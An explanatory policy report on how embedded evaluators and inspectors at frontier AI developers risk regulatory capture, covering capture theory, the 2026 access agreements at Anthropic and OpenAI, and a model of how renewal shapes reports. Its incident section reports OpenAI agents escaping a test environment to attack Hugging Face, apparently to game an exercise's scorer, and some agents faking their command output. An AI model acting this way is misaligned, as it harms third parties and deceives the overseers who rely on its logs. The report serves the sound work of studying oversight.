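# Regulatory Capture Risks When Overseers Work Inside Frontier AI Companies

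## What are access-based oversight and regulatory capture?

Access-based oversight is the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) companies by outsiders with non-public access to unreleased models, internal records, staff and premises. These overseers may be government inspectors, public institutes that test models or private evaluators. Regulatory capture occurs when a company's influence moves its overseer away from the public interest and towards the company's own interests. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, broadcasting and airlines. It is relevant to AI because overseers who need access to a company have to maintain some working relationship with it.

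Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training a model means adjusting it, using a very large amount of computation, until it performs well across a wide range of tasks.

### Why overseers need to get inside

Regulators usually first examine a product when it goes on sale, but Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a frontier AI developer can use a powerful system internally before customers see it, or without ever selling it. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, while customers get versions that refuse dangerous ones. Internal systems may also read the company's private code, write new code and start training other models. A fault at that stage could carry over into later products.

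When a company releases a product, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. When the company keeps a system internal, regulators learn what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators need information to oversee these systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. On their reading in January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither law creates a mechanism for independent verification. Internal systems also change continuously and have no launch date at which to assess them, so the results of a single test soon become outdated. The argument, which rests on legal texts and public statements by company executives, establishes that regulators lack information about internal systems but not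 how much danger this creates.

Overseers get inside AI companies in four main ways. In pre-release testing, they receive a model before launch and have a limited time to find out what it can do, such as whether it would help with a cyberattack. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026) do this testing. In an incident investigation, the overseer reads logs and questions staff to reconstruct a particular event after something has gone wrong. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the developer for a period and assess its practices as well as its models. A resident inspector is a government employee stationed permanently at a site. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear plants, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

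A remote tester sees a model's answers and very little of the company around it, but she also doesn't befriend the staff. A resident inspector can watch how people use the systems, and after a year knows most of them by name. If internal systems keep changing, the case for a lasting presence is strong, but such a presence also gives the company the most time to influence the inspector.

### From the life cycle to weak and strong capture

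In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to fight the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be to take "the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reprints the letter and notes that scholars have often cited it as evidence of capture, but that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

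The letter influenced the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) has a chapter on the life cycle of regulatory commissions. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) describes how such a life cycle would run. A reform movement presses politicians to create an agency, and at first the agency serves the movement. When the movement fades, voters stop rewarding politicians for strict regulation. The industry is then the only group still offering them rewards, so the agency drifts towards it, even without bribery.

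In a later article, *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein observed that safety regulators' idea of the public interest tends to converge with the firm's idea of its business interest, since no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor. Where the technology is new and changing fast, he added, the line between regulating an industry and promoting it may disappear. This describes frontier AI rather well. A developer and an inspector can both sincerely want to avoid a disaster and still differ over how much risk is tolerable or how long a launch should wait, and their shared aim makes that difference easy to overlook.

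The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argues that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" from the start, rather than declining from good beginnings. His classic examples were state weight limits for lorries and occupational licences, which keep competitors out. Stigler held that scholars should deduce a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss object to this method, quoting the economist Roger Noll's point that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

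Weingast notes that some agencies served consumers from the start, which Stigler's view cannot explain, and that others revived after years of serving producers, which the life cycle theory does not allow. In his own model, a captured agency can recover once the public begins to vote on the issue again. He tested the three accounts against Congress's budgets for agencies in five fields, including nuclear power. His model fitted best everywhere except at the Food and Drug Administration, where none of the accounts worked. He called the results preliminary, and budgets are an indirect measure of whom an agency serves, but the results are some evidence against treating capture as a one-way process.

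In a definition that much later work builds on, Carpenter and Moss consider regulation captured when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The definition covers how rules are applied as well as how they are written, so it includes the work of inspectors. It also covers what they call corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker or less burdensome. Stigler described firms that wanted more regulation to keep out rivals. A company with an inspector on site would more plausibly want a milder inspector, so corrosive capture is the more relevant risk here.

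They then separate weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the arrangement or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, put this in a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the net benefit below which the policy is not worth having. Capture is strong when

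B − K − C < η

and weak when C is too small to tip the balance. Take invented numbers: a testing scheme with benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cutoff of 1 can lose up to 5 to capture and still be worth keeping. The amount of influence does not settle the matter alone. A scheme with a large margin can absorb a lot of it, while a marginal scheme can turn harmful after a little.

An inspection scheme can also fail in a way that makes η higher than it looks. If a captured inspector's presence persuades legislators that somebody is watching, they may not pursue anything better. In 1892, Olney saw that a commission would appeal to the railways because it would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while being almost entirely nominal.

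### Material and cultural capture

Capture can act on what overseers stand to gain or lose, or on what they believe. Material capture works through incentives such as money, the prospect of a job, or the threat of retaliation, and the overseer knows, or could know, that these are swaying his judgment. An overseer can be culturally captured while remaining honest. As Moss and Carpenter describe it, regulators absorb the industry's worldview so thoroughly that they come to think they serve the public best by advancing the industry's agenda. An older phrase for this in inspectors is "going native". The distinction matters for remedies because a ban on taking company jobs does nothing about an inspector who never wanted one but finds the company's engineers convincing.

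Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it fits cultural capture poorly. An evaluator who spends a year inside a developer may come to admire its engineers and start giving them the benefit of the doubt. If nobody at the company planned this, it is not capture under their definition. Requiring intent is sensible when accusing a company, and it is part of the strict standard of proof they set for such claims, but it is less useful for designing an inspection scheme. The public loses the same scrutiny whether or not anyone planned the influence, so a broader definition that includes unplanned influence suits inspectors better.

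### What the research on AI policy covers

The most systematic account of capture in AI policy comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, who combined a review of the literature with 17 interviews. They count something as capture only if a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers brought it about. Bad policy without such influence does not qualify, and neither does influence that does no harm. They sort the outcomes into three groups:

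- the content of policy, for instance rules too weak to protect the public, or rules that shut out new competitors;
- enforcement, for instance exceptions for particular companies;
- the structure of government, for instance an agency without the money to enforce its rules.

An inspector's failings would mostly show up under enforcement.

Wei and colleagues also list 15 mechanisms of influence. Most writing on the subject focuses on lobbying, but nine of the 15 apply to inspectors with little change. The examples on the right apply the paper's definitions to someone who works inside a developer.

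| Mechanism | What it could look like for an inspector |
|---|---|
| Private threats | The company hints that a harsh report will end the inspector's access |
| Revolving door | The inspector hopes for a job at the company, or used to have one |
| Agenda-setting | The company settles which risks count and which tests measure them |
| Information management | Staff show some records and hold back others |
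| Information overload | Staff hand over more documents than anyone could read |
| Group identity | The inspector regards the company's researchers as his own kind of people |
| Relationship networks | The inspector's friends work at the company |
| Status | The inspector defers to researchers with bigger reputations |
| Private regulator capture | A commercial evaluator softens its findings to keep a client |

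Advocacy, campaign donations, public relations and influence over the media work mainly on legislators and the public. Procedural obstruction and academic capture can also affect overseers, because a company can stall an inspection much as it can stall a standards committee, and evaluators may come from university laboratories that companies fund.

The interviews cover lawmaking much more than inspection. The researchers conducted them in January and February 2024 and note that nobody in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was then enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Experts brought up agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. None of them thought companies were using private threats, and none suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry. These two findings reveal little about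 the risks for inspectors in 2026, because in early 2024 there was hardly any access for companies to threaten, and hardly any overseers worked inside a company where they might come to identify with it. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded people then working for companies that develop general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think that US policy already amounted to capture. The majority worried about regulation that is too weak or absent, and only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors.

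*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, is a newer catalogue that is longer and looser. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. It treats governments as partners in capture as well as targets. One of its two most frequent categories, "elusion of law", covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A company can break copyright law without capturing anyone, so the count is probably too broad for judging overseers. News coverage is also unlikely to reveal an inspector who quietly drops a finding. Birhane and colleagues describe the study as interpretive and do not claim to measure the extent of capture.

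### Three things that look like capture

An overseer may miss a serious problem simply because they don't know enough. Moss and Carpenter report an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that in complex fields, even regulators who honestly pursue the public interest have to get specialised information from business, so their decisions look friendly to industry. This may be the best result available if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation at all. Overseers of frontier AI could easily depend on companies in this way. Training can fix ignorance, and a better-trained inspector who is free of other pressures should disagree with the company more often. If the inspector learns more and still never disagrees, ignorance was not the explanation, though the company may simply have few problems.

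A lack of money or staff is harder to distinguish from capture. Wei and colleagues include an underfunded agency among their examples of captured outcomes, which is right if companies lobbied to keep its budget small. But a legislature with other priorities could also underfund the agency, and its inspectors would miss the same things, so the two cases differ only in why the budget is small.

The government of the day can also control an agency. Ministers and presidents can tell it to go easy on an industry for their own reasons, such as growth, rivalry with another country or a campaign promise. Among the studies that Moss and Carpenter summarise, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration measurably changed how it acted, beyond any influence from the mining industry. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management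 Service, the offshore oil regulator that many people called a textbook case of capture after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. He found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected legislators also pushed it to favour the industry, and that the legislators had given it aims that may have been incompatible.

When an elected government decides to regulate lightly, it can claim to be acting in the public interest, though others may dispute that claim. This makes it hard to judge whether an AI overseer has been captured. A testing institute that goes quiet after a change of government may be following a lawful instruction, but that instruction may itself be the result of company lobbying. In that case, the government can be captured even if the institute's inspectors have done nothing wrong.

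### The routes to an overseer

A company's influence can reach an overseer in several ways:

1. Dependence on access: the company can end the arrangement, and the overseer knows it.
2. Choice and money: the company picks the evaluator and pays the bill.
3. Control of information: staff decide what an inspector sees, even one with a desk in the building.
4. Familiarity: daily contact brings the inspector round to the company's way of seeing things.
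5. Job moves: overseers come from the company or hope to go there.
6. Pressure from above: the company persuades the inspector's superiors, who change or bury the finding.
7. Control of publication: the company removes material from a report before outsiders read it.

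## Who can look inside AI companies, and on what terms?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, overseers see unreleased models and internal records because a developer has agreed to show them. In the European Union, the AI Act gives officials legal powers to demand access. When access is voluntary, the developer chooses whom to admit and on what conditions, and it can let the arrangement lapse. As of December 2026, the terms vary widely. Some testers query a model remotely before its launch, while six people from one nonprofit have laptops and office space at Anthropic.

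### Government testing institutes

The US testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026, is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of about $10 million a year. It first made agreements with developers in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company would give the institute early access to its next major model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements in August. The agreements are voluntary, so the centre cannot order a company to hand over a model.

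In July 2025 the institute's specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents searched for new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI called this a preliminary step into a new kind of testing. Such work can be technically demanding and helps make a product more secure, but the government learns little from it about how OpenAI uses more powerful systems internally.

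The centre also sits inside the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business, and this is the mixture of roles that Bernstein warned about. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes the centre's staff as talented and committed, but he thinks the department's politics hamper them and doubts that they have the administration's full trust. The centre therefore needs the goodwill of both the companies that supply its models and the officials who fund it.

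The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly eight times the US centre's, and it too tests models that developers share voluntarily. The money lets it hire more specialists and run more tests on the models it receives, but doesn't give it a right of entry. If the main developers stopped sharing unreleased models, the institute could test only the products available to everyone else.

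### What private evaluators saw before the autumn

For years, companies have also let private organisations test their models. Since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

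METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on fairly typical terms. OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR's staff could learn a good deal about the model this way, but they learned about the company only from its written answers.

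Earlier in the year, METR had run a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer supplied its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its systems were improving. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to recur periodically, regardless of product launches. This answers part of Kwon and Casper's complaint about internal systems, but METR still relied on what each company chose to send.

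### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside evaluators investigate. According to Leicht, the evaluators had six days and afterwards had to explain publicly how much they had not been allowed to do.

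On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Altman responded with a similar promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. This access would let them check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and look for its blind spots. Anthropic added that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its list of what they would have access to is still useful for judging other arrangements.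 Outsiders who have to request each document in advance mostly can't stumble on problems that nobody asked them to look for, as employees can.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) paraphrases the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its obligation as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither paraphrase mentions employee-like access or a minimum period. A developer could plausibly satisfy such a clause with one competent outside audit, which would fall well short of what Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks before.

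### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced the first substantial arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on AI alignment. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings but kept the right to redact certain kinds of information.

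These terms came out of hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and disclosure of the limits on access.

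METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers, and the others it works with are at an early stage:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
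- Evaluators on the middle tier will get more information and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- The highest tier, METR's, adds employee-like access to those publication rights.

Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, about twenty times the US testing centre's annual budget.

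METR's team worked quickly, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR evidently saw a great deal, but six people are a small team to follow a whole company, and no federal law obliges Anthropic to keep them.

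### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers and engineers. Each organisation's access depends on the question it is there to answer.

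**Apollo Research** has the most closely specified job. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
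4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo can examine relevant code and data and send queries to intermediate checkpoints. It also gets the results of reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards a model for what it does), including the rewards and any available reasoning traces. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on this access, which covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has authorised and may suggest whom to authorise.

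**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It sets its own priorities within that run, and can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and what the company's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. A further study of how well OpenAI's monitoring works has only preliminary agreement and no settled scope. OpenAI gave no duration for METR's work.

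**Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after main training, and what they miss. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This agreement has no announced length either. The newsletter writer thezvi remarks that it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but work done mainly for the company's own researchers is closer to consulting than to oversight.

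### Whether the agreements keep Altman's promise

Several safety researchers think OpenAI's outside assessors don't have enough access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

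Two former OpenAI employees make a similar charge. Tomek Korbak, who was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, calls Altman's phrase an overpromise that OpenAI now wants to "quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni says that in his last week there he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI had fired both men, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance as well as first-hand knowledge, but the published terms alone confirm the main points.

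thezvi adds what is perhaps the most serious objection, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's third claim comes nearest, since it concerns what models have actually done inside the company, and Transluce's follow-up would touch on release decisions. Still, nobody has a general brief to compare what OpenAI has promised with what it does.

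OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, can read the full reports and speak directly to the evaluators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The announcement also links the agreements to the White House Accord but, as thezvi points out, leaves out Altman's pledge of 12 September.

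OpenAI has plausibly done what the Accord's looser language requires, but not what Altman said it would do. The access it gave came with no Slack account, a list of approved colleagues and a six-week contract, and ordinary employees don't work on those terms. The lack of standards is a weak excuse for these limits, because a month earlier Anthropic had given broader access to METR, one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose.

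The narrower design does have advantages, though. Apollo has to reach a conclusion on four specific claims, and readers will be able to see whether it did. Six people with free access to a whole company could easily spend four months learning where things are. OpenAI has also brought in specialists with different methods, whereas Anthropic has so far given deep access to only one team. Access to checkpoints and training records is a real advance on the remote test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The November agreements may be a first phase or the whole programme. That should become clearer in 2027, when OpenAI has to decide whether to extend them.

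### Proposals for a permanent presence

None of OpenAI's announced terms runs longer than four months. Leicht argues in his essay *Send Them In* that outsiders should be present all the time. A few people from an independent organisation would have access to the company's Slack and cafeteria, look through logs and ask to talk to executives. They would have a direct line to government agencies. Whenever something went wrong, the government could also send in a team to investigate and report on what should change.

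He gives a practical reason for watching the company and not just its models. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run. The government may need to step in long before the model is deployed, so testing shortly before launch could be too late.

Leicht would give the task to private evaluators because he thinks the US government lacks the expertise. Several departments are also competing to run AI policy, and skills built in one could go to waste if another won. Private evaluators already know how people in the companies talk and when they are joking, whereas employees would go quiet in a Slack channel if government officials joined it. Politically, he also considers it too intrusive to put officials inside private companies, and wants a layer of separation between the government and the companies.

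The evaluators would only inform the government, which would decide what to do. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts Congress will pass one in time, so he proposes that the White House tell developers what it wants. He expects them to comply for fear of something worse, and he admits this is an objectionable way to govern. Formal agreements or contracts between the government and the evaluators could follow, and eventually legislation.

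Leicht concedes that the familiarity that makes evaluators useful also makes them less likely to confront their hosts. He thinks this problem is much bigger while evaluation is voluntary, and that evaluators could be tougher once the government required it. His argument is convincing about the threat of losing access, but a scheme that relies on phone calls from the White House leaves evaluators dependent on the president, who could stop calling to go easy on the industry. Leicht accepts that the government would have to oversee the evaluators, which requires some of the expertise it currently lacks.

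The other model comes from banking. A proposal on the web forum LessWrong calls for dedicated, continuous supervision of AI developers, modeled on financial regulation, and Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison somewhat flatters Anthropic's arrangement, because bank inspectors work for the state and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's staff have desks at Anthropic but lack that legal standing.

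The table sets the existing arrangements beside Leicht's proposal.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who can end it | What the overseer sees | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (about $10 million a year) | The developer, voluntarily | The developer | Unreleased models; some product security | Test by test, since 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute (about eight times the US centre's budget) | The developer, voluntarily | The developer | Unreleased models | Test by test |
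| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as its risk assessment teams do; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Began in October 2026 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | One review; Anthropic will then consider more |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing | Models, training records and approved staff, for four agreed claims | Four months |
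| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing | One large reinforcement learning run | No announced length |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing | Alignment tests that follow the main training | Six weeks; about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing | The inner workings of models in training | No announced length |
| Leicht's proposal | The developer, under pressure from the White House | In practice, the White House | Slack, logs, staff and executives | Permanent |

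## Can an overseer stay critical when the company can end its access?

Evaluators can keep seeing a developer's unreleased models only if the developer renews their access. If they believe a harsh report makes renewal less likely, they have a reason to soften it, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

The worry that the risk of losing access could discourage scrutiny predates embedded evaluation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* warned that the risk of losing an ordinary user account may alone deter researchers from testing a model if they need the account for other research. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators with privileged access know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that "it comes at a cost".

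### The price of a harsh report

A simple model makes it easier to see when that cost matters. Suppose an overseer thinks the company will renew access with probability p after a mild report and with a lower probability q after a harsh one. Let W be what renewal is worth to the overseer. A mild report then brings pW in expected future access and a harsh one brings qW, so candour costs

(p − q)W

Suppose an overseer weighs the value of publishing a finding at full strength against what it would lose by doing so. It will publish the finding in full if the value is greater, and drop it or tone it down if the loss is greater.

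Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer has a probability p = 0.9 of keeping its access after a mild report and q = 0.6 after a harsh one, and that it values future access at W = 10. A mild report is then worth 9 in expected future access and a harsh one 6, a difference of 3. The overseer would therefore publish a finding it values at 5 but leave out one it values at 2. Readers would still see the most alarming results, so the report would look frank, and they could not tell what the overseer had left out.

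| p | q | W | Cost of candour | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | Starting point |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 1 | The company is more tolerant of criticism |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | Renewal no longer depends on the report |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | The overseer needs renewal less |

If q rises to p, the overseer no longer loses anything by being critical, however much they want to come back. That could happen if the company committed to renewing access whatever the results, or if someone else made the decision, as under a law giving overseers a right of access. W falls when the overseer has other work or other companies to study.

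One way to work out W is to add up future visits. If each period inside the company is worth w, and the overseer expects mild reports to secure renewal with probability p each time, then

W = w + pw + p²w + … = w / (1 − p)

With w = 1 and p = 0.9, this gives the 10 in the first row. An occasional visitor with an even chance of returning has a W of 2, so that visitor loses 0.6 from the same drop of 0.3 in the chance of renewal. An overseer on excellent terms with a company therefore has more to lose from a harsh report than one the company barely tolerates.

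The probabilities p and q are the overseer's guesses, so a company that would never punish a critic still gets softer reports if the overseer fears it might. W can also reflect unselfish motives. Evaluators who think their presence could prevent a disaster will value renewal more than those who just want the work, although they will presumably also put a higher value on publishing a serious finding.

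Several arrangements from autumn 2026 give evaluators much to hope for. Transluce and METR both have the prospect of a follow-up study at OpenAI. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they know its models better and have established a working relationship. A new evaluator can therefore hope to earn more freedom as well as another contract, which raises W.

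Reuters also reported that the companies were discussing a rule to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The purpose was to protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who works at only one company has more to lose by offending it.

Independence standards don't easily address the pressure that comes from a company's control over future access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it cannot address the use of future access to influence current work. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator writes a favourable report because he worries that the company otherwise won't hire him or invite him back. An evaluator's hope of future work is harder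 to cover in a checklist than shares or salaries because it leaves no record.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that dependence affects reports comes from the people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity exercise, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the exercise's automated scorer worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

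METR had recently published its own ideas about how to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. The initial plan at OpenAI allowed two days.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the exercise had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, though the answer could also take some of the blame off OpenAI's model. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and the continuing break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.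 The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

They then made three visits.

1. **29 to 31 July.** The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full contents of the main message board. Their draft recorded that they could not draw confident conclusions.
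2. **5 and 6 August.** Before this visit the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but told OpenAI that they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI took that option, saying that the fuller data would need substantial extra time. The investigators therefore worked on the same 285 or so transcripts, and their checks suggested that these held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%.
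3. **15 and 16 August.** OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. The combined set of about 1,300 covered a bit over 90% of activity on the message board.

The investigators had first planned to stop after two days, but the extra material changed their findings. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked the recorded output of their own commands, which they eventually found in roughly 7% of the transcripts. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account.

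An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company for the means to do its work. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI raised their limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. Wijk and colleagues warn that they could not rule out deception by the model. Greenblatt later wrote on X that such agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

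In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

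This admission is good evidence, because investigators gain nothing by making it. But it is vague. They don't identify the judgement calls, so nobody outside can compare the published text with what they would have written without the worry. They did edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and some of those edits were probably ordinary improvements. The renewal model predicts a report that keeps its main conclusions but gives way on emphasis, because large findings are worth risking access for and small ones are not. However, careful authors who took good advice from a well-informed reader could produce the same report.

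According to the footnote, the investigators also feared putting off AI developers in general, beyond losing METR's own next invitation. In the model, the penalty for candour therefore has to be added up across every company that might be watching. More money or a second client for METR would do little to reduce this fear, because a researcher with no personal interest in returning to OpenAI could still hold back criticism so that Google or Anthropic would grant access next time.

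One of the investigators wrote more bluntly in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that week, calling the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot that might be the last. The institutional report is much drier, but most such reports are, so the contrast is weak evidence of softening. It does suggest that any caution in the report did not extend to what its contributors said under their own names.

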